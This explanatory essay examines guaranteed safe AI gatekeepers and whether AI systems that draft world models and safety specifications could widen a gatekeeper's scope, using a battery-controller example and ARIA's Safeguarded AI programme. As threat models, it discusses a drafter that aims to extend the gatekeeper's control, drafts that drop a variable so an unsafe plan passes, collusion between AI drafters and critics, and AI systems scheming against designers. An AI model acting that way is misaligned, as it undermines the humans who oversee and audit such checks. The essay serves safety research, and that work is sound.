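# AI-written safety specifications and world models, and whether they let a gatekeeper's scope grow

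## How a gatekeeper checks an AI system, and what its scope is

In AI safety, a gatekeeper is an arrangement that blocks an AI system's actions, or its deployment, until a check has shown them to be acceptable. Aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices must already pass demanding certification before anyone may use them, and some researchers want the same for powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named the general approach "guaranteed safe AI". It describes a family of designs in which a mathematical check determines what an AI system may do. The check depends on long and difficult mathematical documents, which the designers expect AI systems to help write. An AI system that drafts the terms of a check helps determine how much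 the check governs, so the gatekeeper's scope might widen without anyone in charge having chosen that.

The usual alternative is testing, in which experts put a model through trials, look for bad behaviour and fix what they find. Dalrymple and colleagues object that a trial which finds nothing proves little. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that failures later fell below 0.4% per decade as the theory of civil engineering improved. They want proofs as well as trials, partly because an AI system, unlike a bridge, might behave differently under inspection.

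### Three components and three criteria

A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, usually with a limit on the probability of harm. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI system meets the specification.

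An AI system might balance an electricity grid by deciding, every few minutes, which power stations run. The world model describes how generators, lines and customers respond to those decisions. The specification might require that the chance of a blackout in the next 24 hours stay below one in 10,000. The verifier can use the world model to check how the system's decisions affect the grid. Without it, the verifier could check only the system's outputs, for instance that it never orders a generator above its rated power.

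Definition 3.1 of the position paper sets three criteria for a guaranteed safe AI system:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee (a proof, a bound on a probability or something comparable) that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
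3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximates them conservatively.

The guarantee holds only "with respect to the world model", so if the model leaves out something that matters, the grid can fail even when the proof is flawless. The coverage requirement is meant to prevent this, but it applies only to what is "relevant". Dalrymple and colleagues add that the world model need not be a complete model of the world, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will work. Somebody, or some AI system, therefore has to judge what counts as relevant.

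### The check as a formula

In its simplest form the check is one inequality that must hold many times over. A plan π passes if:

for every m in M: Pr(π violates φ, according to m) ≤ ε

The plan being checked is π. It may be a single action or a policy, which is a rule that chooses the AI system's next action based on everything it has observed so far. The plan must not violate the condition φ, for instance "no blackout in the next 24 hours". M is the class of world models that the gatekeeper's owners accept, and m is any one of them. Pr is the probability that m assigns to a violation if the AI system follows π, and ε is the limit on that probability, here 0.0001. Together, φ and ε make up the specification in the definition above.

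A plan must meet the limit under every model in M, not just on average. Suppose M holds three models of the grid, which give the chance of a blackout under a plan as 0.00002, 0.00003 and 0.00015. The average is below 0.00007, which is within the limit, but the plan fails because the third model's figure is too high. Adding a model to M can therefore never enlarge the permitted set, the plans that the gatekeeper lets through, and removing one can never shrink it.

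The design uses a class of models because some uncertainty, known as Knightian uncertainty, can't be given probabilities. For example, nobody can say how likely an unprecedented market crash is, but a careful modeller still has to allow for one. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains an earlier form of the design, Kolly and Segerie describe the aim as a set of models large enough that reality is close to at least one of them, with the AI system judged by the worst case across the set.

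Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, formulates the check in nearly the same way, but with a family of possible starting conditions in place of the class of models. His sample specification requires a probability below one in 10,000 that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would not have come to harm if the controller had done nothing. The comparison with doing nothing makes the gatekeeper's scope much narrower. Without it, every injury the model predicts would count against the plan, including those the AI system had no part in.

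A gatekeeper can check a whole controller before deployment or check each action during operation. Dalrymple describes a version of per-action checking in which the verifier must certify, before every action, that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the certification fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over.

#### Sound over-approximation

No model of a grid's customers will predict what each of them does, but a sound over-approximation does not have to. It is a model that includes everything that could really happen, along with some things that could not. Drivers use one when they pass a child on the kerb. Most children stay on the pavement, but the driver assumes that this one might step out at any moment, and goes slowly enough to stop. The assumption is sound because it includes everything the child could do, even though much of what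 it includes will never happen.

A proof that a plan is safe under every behaviour in such a model also holds in the real world, provided the real behaviour is among them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this method particularly for modelling people, because they doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They would have the model list a set of possible behaviours for each person and make the verifier check every one. This reduces usefulness, because a plan that is safe in reality may fail the check due to behaviour that nobody would ever show.

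#### Proof certificates

A proof certificate records the reasoning that shows why a plan passes, in a form that a very simple program can check. Finding a proof may take enormous ingenuity, but checking one takes only a few hundred lines of code, which people can write and inspect themselves. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for the proof, because the checker will reject a false one. The certificate establishes that π satisfies φ and ε relative to M, but not that M and φ were the right things to check against.

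### The ladders, and the rungs where AI does the writing

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining each component by how much safety each way would provide if it worked. The right-hand column in the two tables below marks where AI helps write the component.

| Level | World model | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | None |
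| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Training produces the whole model, in a form people cannot read |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models that humans have made | AI writes the models |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts audit in full | AI may write the models |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | AI may write the models |
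| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | None |

| Level | Safety specification | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges follows its intuitions | None |
| 2 | Natural-language rules | A black-box AI system interprets the rules |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | None |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, neural networks underneath | The networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
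| 5 | A specification built from parts, each of which people audit | AI writes the parts |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | None |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | Open |

An AI system acts as a drafter, meaning that it writes or revises the text the verifier uses, mainly at world-model levels 2 and 3 and at specification level 5. At world-model level 3, experts then read all of the text. At level 2, they instead test whether the generator gives enough weight to models they already know, such as those in the scientific literature. This test should catch a generator that has missed something scientists know, but it looks much less suited to catching one that has added something nobody asked for.

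Engineers build world models by hand for aircraft controllers, where they know or control the environment. For systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or fragile ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues think a fully manual model may be impossible, and they propose that language models write the world model as a program. They also expect AI systems to suggest specifications, criticise proposed ones and produce cases where two candidate specifications give different results. A single gatekeeper can use rigorous models of its own sensors and less rigorous ones of the society around them.

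Level 3 of the specification ladder covers limited properties, level 6 comprehensive ones and level 7 everything people might want. Moving up the ladder for more safety therefore means, in part, bringing more of the world within the gatekeeper's scope. The source for the ladder does not discuss this link at length.

Verifiers are also rated on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10, and only the top three levels would give strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier tests the AI system and can report at any moment how much of the space of possible situations it has not yet covered. Level 9 gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold, relative to the world model. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read. These levels are still goals for frontier AI systems. In *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from an international conference,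 Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) judged that existing methods could not yet give strong assurances about how such systems behave.

### Scope, and how it differs from strictness

A gatekeeper's scope is what its checks cover, and it has four parts: outcomes, variables, a time span and systems. For the grid, the outcomes are those named in the specification, perhaps blackouts and injuries to line workers. The variables are what the world model tracks, such as demand, wind and line temperature. The time span might be a day or ten years. The systems might be one controller, or that controller and the software that schedules electric car charging.

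Scope varies enormously across the examples in the position paper. At one end is a program that translates code from one programming language to another, where the gatekeeper has little to rule on beyond the behaviour of two pieces of software. At the other is an AI system that designs interventions to stabilise the climate, for which the world model has to describe the planet. (The word has another use nearby. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis of the British programme, from May 2026, means by "scope" the kinds of system that people are able to model and verify at all.)

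A longer time span widens the gatekeeper's scope but weakens its guarantee. Suppose the world model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step. By Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, a proof that a plan stays safe for n steps then justifies a confidence of at least 0.999 to the power n, which is 99% for 10 steps and about 37% for 1,000. They suggest deploying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes a new check.

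A gatekeeper can become stricter, and so block more plans, without its scope growing. Kolly and Segerie repeat an example from Dalrymple: a person who doesn't understand music can still be confident that their hearing is safe as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. Lowering the limit to 70 would make the rule stricter, since it would stop more concerts, but the rule would still only cover loudness. If whoever enforces the limit also began to assess lyrics, their scope would widen, even if they never stopped a song.

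*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for any non-trivial class of dangerous behaviour, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. A guardrail that blocks all the dangerous programs must therefore block some harmless ones too. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives the example of a plan that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The plan is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Trial runs of up to a million steps turn up nothing wrong, yet no gatekeeper can at present certify it. Both results concern programs in general, and a gatekeeper that accepts only plans of some simpler form may escape them. Still, they show that harmless plans can fail the check however narrow the gatekeeper's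 scope is, so a long list of blocked plans is poor evidence that its scope has grown.

A gatekeeper can even permit more plans when its scope grows. For example, wind cools power lines, which lets them carry more current safely. A world model that leaves out wind must assume still air to be sound, so the gatekeeper blocks some plans that it could prove safe with a model that includes wind. Adding wind to the model widens the scope and lets more plans through. A change in scope therefore can't be determined from the number of refusals, only by reading the specification and the world model.

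### Why the design counts as non-agentic, and three ways its scope could grow

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, trace agency to three properties: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. This includes a chess program that prefers winning to losing, but not a classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities. They argue that the worst dangers require all three properties together, so a very intelligent system without goals could safely check the actions of one that has them. Their proposed guardrail estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

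A verifier fits this description of a system without goals, however good it is at mathematics. Once somebody has fixed the plan, the models, the condition and the limit, there is only one right answer to whether the plan passes, and the verifier has no goals for the grid that would bias it towards yes or no.

"Non-agentic" is a fair description of the verifier, but it is a hope about the rest of the arrangement. A specification is meant to rank outcomes, and the design relies on people to choose the ranking and write it down where others can dispute it. The AI system being checked may be as goal-directed as its makers like, because Dalrymple and colleagues place no conditions on how they built it. An earlier form of the plan was called "open agency architecture". Kolly and Segerie explain that the design was meant to work like an agency in the sense of an international organisation, with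 many people and separate parts, rather than like a single agent.

Scope growth means that a gatekeeper's scope widens without anyone with authority over the gatekeeper deciding that it should. This could happen in three ways.

Intrinsic growth comes from the aims or learned tendencies of an AI system inside the gatekeeper. For example, a drafter might have learned in training to keep adding outcomes for safety's sake, or it might aim to have the gatekeeper control more.

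Institutional growth comes from the people and organisations that commission, approve and use the gatekeeper. Engineers might reuse the grid model for a neighbouring system because it is convenient, and busy reviewers might sign the paperwork, even though no one decided that the gatekeeper should cover both systems.

Rule-driven growth can happen without anyone intending it, because the design requires the world model to cover every relevant effect. Dalrymple notes that a lockdown changes the demand on a power grid and that vaccine research changes an epidemic. He uses these examples to show why models from different fields should fit together, but they also show how a model of a power grid could come to include an epidemic. The modeller can avoid this by over-approximating. If the model allows demand to fall by half for any reason, it can leave out the epidemic as long as no lockdown would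 cut demand further, but the gatekeeper will then block more plans.

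## How drafting by AI settles what gets checked

Whether a model of a power grid includes an epidemic depends on who writes the model and what they consider relevant. An AI drafter has to turn a request in ordinary language into a text precise enough for a verifier, so it must fill the many gaps the request leaves.

### From a request to an accepted specification

Suppose a company runs a local electricity network with a large battery and wants an AI controller to decide when the battery charges and discharges. The company asks for a gatekeeper that will "make sure the battery doesn't overload the network".

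Safeguarded AI, the British programme that Dalrymple founded, has a detailed plan for turning requests like this into mathematics. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, backs the programme with £59 million.

In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple lists the drafting tasks he wanted AI systems to do. The systems would extract physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, and mathematical models from scientific papers. They would propose ways to combine this material into a probabilistic model, correct data that looked inconsistent, and sometimes conjecture a model from measurements alone. For the battery, the drafter might read the line's rated current from a drawing, fit a model of demand to several years of meter readings, and define "overload" as a condition on the line's current.

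Experts would question the draft in comment threads, much as programmers review each other's code. Dalrymple also allowed for AI systems discussing parts of the model with each other. In February 2025, a call for proposals from Dalrymple's programme asked for software that would help the people affected state what they want before this review, and help experts revise the model and the specification afterwards if a counterexample turns up. So when a plan fails the check, people can change the plan, the model or the specification. The specification they accept may have been through many versions, and the gatekeeper's scope can change with each one.

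Along the way, the drafter makes at least five kinds of choice:

1. Which variables exist. The model might track only demand and the battery's charge, or also the weather and the temperature of the line. The specification can't refer to anything that the model lacks.
2. Which outcomes count as harm. An overload could mean one second above the rated current, or an hour. A cold house might count as harm too.
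3. How far ahead to look. The limit could apply to a day, a month or the battery's whole life.
4. What stays uncertain. The drafter can describe demand with one probability distribution or with a range of them, and has to decide how wide the range is.
5. Which defaults fill the gaps. If the specification compares the controller with doing nothing, "nothing" could mean leaving the battery idle or repeating the last instruction. If a meter once recorded an enormous spike in demand, the drafter has to keep the reading or delete it as a fault.

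Some of these choices are easy to miss. Deleting the spike may remove from the model the kind of evening that would overload the line, yet it looks like routine tidying. Dalrymple's sample specification limits the chance that a controller injures someone, but the drafter can write the definition of "injured". A drafter can therefore change what counts as harm without changing the limit on its probability. Dalrymple warns that even a fully transparent model has free parameters, and that in areas such as crime both the parameters and the structure of a model can hide bias.

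### Five plans under four drafts

The battery controller can follow any of five plans, A to E. The first draft of the specification limits the chance of an overload in the coming month to 1%, and the world model covers demand, the battery and the temperature of the line. The table compares this draft with three others.

| Draft | Figures that decide the result | Plans that pass | Effect on scope |
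|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Overload: A 0.2%, B 0.5%, C 0.8%, D 2%, E 5% | A, B, C | Starting point |
| First draft plus a 1% limit on interrupted household heating | Interrupted heating: B 3%, all others below 1% | A, C | Wider |
| The same, with more uncertainty about demand | Worst-case overload: A 0.4%, C 1.4% | A | No further change |
| First draft without the temperature of the line | Overload: D 0.9% | A, B, C, D | Narrower |

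Plan B fails the heating limit because it sometimes leaves the battery empty on cold evenings, when some homes depend on it. The gatekeeper now checks an outcome that the company never mentioned, so its scope has widened. The change may well be an improvement, and it isn't scope growth if the company reads the new clause and agrees to it.

In the third draft, the drafter allows for a wider range of demand patterns by adding models to M, the class of accepted world models. Plan C now fails. The gatekeeper has become stricter, but its scope is the same as in the second draft. Each of these two edits removes one plan, which leaves the company with plan A, although nobody there chose it.

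The last draft is the first draft with the line's temperature removed. Current warms a line, and a hot line can safely carry less, so a model that omits this effect understates the risk of heavy use. Plan D's calculated chance of an overload falls from 2% to 0.9%, and the gatekeeper approves the plan. The drafter could have removed the variable safely by assuming that the line is always as hot as it can get, which is a sound over-approximation. The gatekeeper would then still have rejected plan D.

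The verifier makes no mistake in any of the four cases. But if the first model was right, plan D will overload the line in about one month out of 50.

The time span can matter just as much. Suppose the drafter had applied the 1% limit to a year instead of a month, and the monthly risks are independent. Plan A's chance of an overload during the year would be 1 − 0.998^12, or about 2.4%, and no plan would pass. The company's request fits a monthly or a yearly limit equally well.

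### Why a request can't settle every choice

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish several reasons people leave things out of requests. A speaker may expect the listener to infer a clear intention, or may trust the listener to choose well. A speaker may also discover a preference only on seeing a result, or may truly not care.

The battery company presumably means its own network and expects everyone to understand that. It may be happy for engineers to define an overload. It may not realize that it cares about household heating until it sees plan B. The drafter can't tell from the request which of these applies to a given gap. The company may have left out heating because it thought the need to protect it was too obvious to state, or because it considers heating someone else's responsibility.

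A drafter using a formal language often has to choose anyway. Wagner and colleagues compare this to translation. An English speaker can describe what a nurse did without giving the nurse's gender, but in some languages the translator must either pick one or add that the original doesn't specify it. Similarly, a limit on the probability of an overload needs a time span, even if the company never thought about one. The drafter can leave some matters open by making the model cover a range of possibilities, but must then choose the range. In the third draft, the choice of range was enough to block plan C.

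The company could write a longer request, but Wagner and colleagues prove a limit on how much this helps. Let H be the average number of bits needed to single out the specification that the company wants from all those it might have wanted. Let R be the redundancy of the formal language, meaning the extra length it uses beyond that minimum. Let Δ be the extra length that comes from using ordinary language, which has to serve for every subject, to describe something so specialised. The formal text then takes H + R bits, while a request that conveys σ bits about the specification takes at least σ + Δ. The request can be shorter than the formal text only if:

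σ < H + R − Δ

Suppose H is 9,000 bits, R is 1,000 and Δ is 3,000. The formal text takes 10,000 bits. A request in ordinary language can be shorter only if it conveys fewer than 7,000 bits of H, which leaves the drafter to supply more than 2,000. A request that conveyed all 9,000 would take at least 12,000 bits, so the company would write less by writing the specification itself.

The theorem considers only the length of a request. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that formal languages also take effort to learn, so a company might prefer writing 12,000 bits of English to 10,000 bits of logic. The result also matters only where Δ is larger than R, which they expect of specialised languages but do not prove in general. A stronger reason requests stay incomplete is that people discover some of their preferences late, so a company that hasn't yet realised it cares about heating can't include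 it in a request of any length.

Programmers already face this problem on a small scale. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking an AI system to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appears more than once. A human programmer would rely on knowledge of the field or ask, while a language model follows patterns in its training data and usually keeps one copy. Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because the intention exists only in the user's head.

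One remedy is to have the AI system ask users what they want. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with the tool and 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the method should also work for specifications. A drafter could write one version with a heating limit and one without, find that they give different results for plan B, and ask the company which result it wants.

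This method finds only the gaps that the candidates fill differently. If training has led the drafter to express such limits per month, all its drafts will use a month, and nobody will ask the company about a year. Questions of this kind are therefore least likely to reveal the defaults that a drafter applies most consistently.

### What ARIA's programme leaves to people

Dalrymple's reason for involving AI in the modelling came from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued from the history of AI that general methods which use ever more computing power eventually beat systems built on researchers' own knowledge. Dalrymple quotes Sutton's view that researchers should not build the contents of the world into their systems, because "their complexity is endless".

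Dalrymple concluded that the programme should write a meta-ontology, a framework in which others can construct ontologies, rather than an ontology itself. An ontology lists the kinds of thing in the world and how they can relate to each other. Differential equations are one example of a meta-ontology, since they can describe a battery or a rabbit population without having a built-in concept of either. AI "copilots" of roughly human ability would then develop the models for each application, with human experts supervising.

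Using a meta-ontology instead of a fixed ontology makes it easier for a gatekeeper's scope to grow, because a drafter can introduce almost any variable. If a fixed ontology had no way to express household heating, no drafter could add a heating limit. Dalrymple also wanted the models to cover "all the causal pathways" by which an AI system could cause harm in its task, and a rule requiring this could expand the scope further.

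Sutton's argument is about which methods work best, so it supports letting machines discover how the world behaves, but not letting them decide which parts of the world a safety check should cover. Dalrymple kept that decision with people. He required human teams to audit the models before anyone based a guarantee on them. Groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications, and decide whether each deployment should go ahead. The first teams working on applications would draft their models and specifications by hand, because the AI tools would not be ready.

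In April 2025, Dalrymple's programme called for proposals for a machine-learning strand. The call added a further safeguard by keeping the most powerful AI from writing the model or the specification. AI assistants at or below human level would help experts write both. A much more capable system, too dangerous to deploy directly, would stay in a secure environment and search for solutions and proofs. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop both kinds of system under strict security and governance. People would do less of the drafting over time, though, because ARIA wanted the strand to "increasingly assist and automate" the work of putting human knowledge into formal terms.

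ARIA cancelled the strand in November 2025, before choosing an organisation. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model from the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive "by default", and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the money to the tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

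Before the pivot, an organisation answerable to the programme was going to train the drafter. Now the drafter will be a general-purpose model from an AI company, with whatever habits it acquired in that company's training. The programme may still have some influence on later models, because ARIA intends to publish its tools openly and Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use them in training.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She expects fleets of AI agents to produce formally verified software, models and control systems far faster than people could. The intended users of the tools have changed accordingly. In 2024, Dalrymple wanted tools that experts in a field could use without being mathematicians. ARIA's description of its theory projects refers to languages for teams of humans "and, later, AI systems". Ammann now expects AI agents to use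 the tools most.

Ammann wants people, not the agents, to decide what counts as safe. People would still state their goals, write specifications together with AI systems, audit the results and settle how much risk is acceptable. She argues that these tasks become more important as AI takes over the search for proofs, because any trust still needed then rests on the specifications and assumptions. The experts of 2024 supervised copilots while they wrote, whereas Ammann wants a small team to steer and audit a much larger fleet of agents. People would keep the same authority over the text but read a smaller share of it, using new review tools that direct their attention to where it matters most.

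Ammann's plan assumes that the agents can speed up the work without anyone trusting them blindly, but she notes that the gain depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The programme is still considering whether it can assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

For now, the programme is mostly testing these ideas on software. Ammann still lists controlling energy systems as a possible use, but ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and is letting the existing projects finish. A draft can involve a lot of human enquiry. In one of these projects, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of those chains.

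The new £20 million is for cybersecurity. Under ARIA's call of May 2026, three to six teams will build software components and prove that they are secure, working in eight-week cycles. Each cycle has six weeks of building and proving, one week of attacks by a separate team, and one week to review the result and choose the next target. ARIA expects AI to be central to the work and warns that proposals without it are unlikely to succeed. In early December 2026, ARIA was still accepting applications and had not yet announced the first teams.

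People make the main decisions about scope in these projects. The teams choose which attacks to consider and where the proof should stop, ARIA's staff approve every target, and the teams must publish their specifications. One of ARIA's sample projects is a system that controls which devices can reach each other on a private network. The proof would cover how devices join and how they lose access. It would take for granted the service that issues their identities and the encrypted connection between devices. If a drafter later extended the proof to the identity service, anyone could see the change by comparing the two versions. Nobody can make that comparison with the battery company's request, because the company never specified what the gatekeeper should leave alone.

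ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, and the week of attacks is partly meant to reveal what is missing. The attacks are much less likely to reveal unnecessary requirements, since these rarely create weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

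## The view that drafts carry no authority of their own

In ARIA's current plan, AI agents write most of the text and people decide what counts as safe. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI think this keeps authority with people, because a draft is only a proposal until somebody adopts it. Dalrymple and Ammann defend that view, as do the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who helped write the position paper. In Tegmark and Omohundro's own version, though, people write the specification themselves.

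Their argument has five steps:

1. A draft is inert text. It has no effect on the gatekeeper until somebody accepts it.
2. People audit the draft before they accept it, so trust in the gatekeeper starts with them and not with the drafter.
3. Finding a proof is hard but checking one is easy, so nobody has to trust the AI system that searches for proofs.
4. Every assumption is in writing, and people can compare each version with the one before.
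5. A specification has a point of full satisfaction. A system that has reached it gains nothing by doing more.

The argument doesn't require the drafter to have no goals, though Bengio hopes to build one that has none. Even if a drafter had the goal of giving the gatekeeper control of the whole electricity industry, that goal would do no harm as long as people rejected the drafts that served it.

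### Proposals, critics and separate roles

The idea of an AI system that only proposes comes largely from *The Open Agency Model*, by Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. Drexler wanted to replace the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent that forms goals, plans in private and then acts. In an "open agency", generative models propose many different plans, independent critics help to select one, and separate agents carry it out in small steps, with a schedule and a budget. Users of language models already discard most of what the models produce, and a discarded plan has no effect. Drexler had in mind tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, where he thinks merging planning, management and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks.

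The model assigns roles to systems without limiting how capable they are, and Drexler notes that a very capable system could fill any of the roles. A draft is therefore safe because of its role in the arrangement, even if a very capable system wrote it.

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, applied the idea to world models and specifications in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022. He described two kinds of AI drafter. "Modellers" would turn scientific data into formal models, leaving people with work closer to code review. "Elicitors" would help people express what they want in the language of those models.

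Drexler's account suits plans better than specifications. His everyday example is travel planning, where the AI system suggests options and then only has to make the reservations. If a traveller accepts a bad itinerary, the harm is limited to one trip, but if a company accepts a bad specification, the gatekeeper applies it to every later plan.

Being able to reject a draft also helps little if all the alternatives share the same defaults, which is why Drexler asks for diverse proposals and independent critics. Dalrymple is convinced by Drexler's argument that designers can prevent AI systems from colluding, but thinks it takes careful design and large ensembles. He expects the probability of collusion in a game between only two systems to approach 1 as they become more superintelligent. By that estimate, a single AI critic is a poor safeguard against a very capable AI drafter.

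A draft also lacks authority only while a person decides whether the gatekeeper uses it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that only a trivial loop of code separates an AI system that just answers questions from an agent, because somebody can ask it for the best action and send the answer straight to a robot. Similarly, a script that adopts each new draft once it passes some automatic tests would turn a drafter's proposals into decisions.

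People will be tempted to write that script. One reader of Drexler's essay worried that human decisions would make an open agency too slow. Another replied that AI models could do the evaluating too, since nobody could check the terabytes of instructions for something like nanoscale surgery.

### People as the root of trust

If acceptance gives a draft its authority, people have to understand what they accept. Dalrymple expressed this as a path that every large effect on the world should follow:

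L → H → W

What machines have learned (L) may influence the world (W) only through human understanding (H), and the designers discard whatever people can't understand. Dalrymple thinks this is feasible for world models but not for policies. In Go, for example, the rules are simple, but the best way to play is beyond any human player.

He also responded to the objection that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. He hoped that the best formal descriptions would turn out to be surprisingly short. He also pointed to Google's several billion lines of code, each reviewed by at least three people, which he considers highly reliable. AI assistants could help too, but he warned that reading a language model's output is no substitute for understanding the formal text. This warning applies to ARIA's later plan for AI assistants to help write and review models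 and specifications.

Experiments would have to show how well reviewers do this in practice, but even a reviewer who understood every line could miss scope growth. Someone reviewing code usually knows what the program is for and checks whether the change serves that purpose, while a specification reviewer also has to ask whether a clause belongs there at all. An engineer at the battery company could understand the limit on interrupted heating perfectly, find it sensible, and never ask whether the company wanted a gatekeeper that rules on heating. Dalrymple's path through H removes what people can't follow, but it lets through a clear and reasonable clause that nobody requested.

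This view depends on human experts auditing the drafts. Ammann writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the designers do not want to automate world modelling fully, because an AI system could make mistakes or scheme against them. She wants narrow AI systems, trained to be fluent in the modelling language, to assist human experts, who ideally can still audit the models in full. She therefore accepts that an AI system could influence the gatekeeper through a draft nobody reviewed. Safety depends more on that audit with the fleets of capable agents in her May 2026 thesis.

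### What the gap between finding and checking covers

The third step is the most secure, because a proof checker will reject a false proof no matter who wrote it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small trial he ran with Ziming Liu. They trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automated tool to extract the method it had learned as Python code, and proved in a verification language that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. They didn't need to trust the network or the tool, because they couldn't have completed the proof if the code were faulty.

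They did need to know what addition is, but everyone agrees on that, so the specification wasn't difficult. In Tegmark's version of the design, a human writes the specification anyway.

Dalrymple has a more general rule for what untrusted AI systems may do. In his 2022 design, they guide algorithms in which a bad guess can slow the computation but cannot make the answer wrong. An AI system that searches for proofs fits this rule, but a drafter does not, because the right answer depends on the model it writes. The battery's drafter got plan D approved just by leaving the line's temperature out of the model, although the verifier made no mistake.

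Ammann proposes restricting the searcher further by requiring proof that its answer is unique as well as correct, because an AI system might hide something harmful in its choice among several correct answers. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Three plans pass under the battery's first draft, so a system free to name any of them or decline has four options and can convey up to two bits. A rule such as "the cheapest plan that passes" would reduce that to one bit.

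A drafter has much more freedom. When a request leaves 2,000 bits of the specification for the drafter to supply, many specifications fit the request equally well, so no proof of uniqueness can help.

#### Is it easier to check coverage than to achieve it?

A program checks a proof by comparing each of a finite number of steps with fixed rules. It can't check in this way whether a specification covers the right things, because that depends partly on what the specification leaves out.

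Machines that make DNA to order show the difficulty, since supporters of the design have proposed at least three different checks for them:

| Proposal | What the gatekeeper checks |
|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues | Whether a sequence could help to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health |
| Ammann | Whether any protein that a virus encodes could help it enter a human cell |
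| Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's reply | Whether the sequence is on a list of safe ones, drawn up for instance by a biosafety board |

All three are sensible, and a proof checker would work equally well with any of them, but their scopes are very different. Ammann's check doesn't cover toxic chemicals, and she acknowledges that it would block some helpful gene therapies. Omohundro's leaves a drafter almost nothing to decide, because experts fix the scope by naming sequences one at a time. But the gatekeeper blocks every harmless sequence that the experts haven't yet named.

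Counterexamples are a partial substitute for a proof of coverage. Dalrymple wanted some elicitors to look for scenarios that satisfy the current specification but that people would strongly disapprove of. A person might recognise such a scenario in a few seconds, even though finding it might mean searching through millions of possibilities.

The comparison with proofs is limited, though. A valid proof settles the question it addresses, and checking it doesn't depend on the searcher's diligence. A counterexample reveals only one omission in the specification. If the search finds none, people can't tell whether the specification is complete or the searcher was lazy or dishonest.

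Dalrymple's elicitors also look for bad plans that pass. A clause that nobody asked for would make good plans fail, so someone would have to search for those too. Over-approximation also makes good plans fail, so reviewers would have to trace each failure to its cause.

Mathematicians have a better way to test a translation from ordinary language. Dalrymple and colleagues describe training an AI system to turn informal mathematics into formal statements. They would count a translation as correct if a prover can prove it and it is as useful for proving other statements as the original was, so no person has to read it. But this test works because each theorem is connected to many others. A request to stop a battery from overloading a network has no comparable set of consequences to test a translation against.

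### Comparing versions

The fourth step gives people a way to notice scope growth. Dalrymple's 2022 design has a version-control system, like those programmers use, for the world model, and another for people's preferences. The first would record every edit, who reviewed it, where reviewers deferred to each other and where they agreed to disagree. Scope growth is by definition a change that nobody in authority decided on, so an investigator would need this record of decisions to identify it. Ammann contrasts this openness with training a language model on a written "constitution", where it is unclear how the principles affect the model's behaviour.

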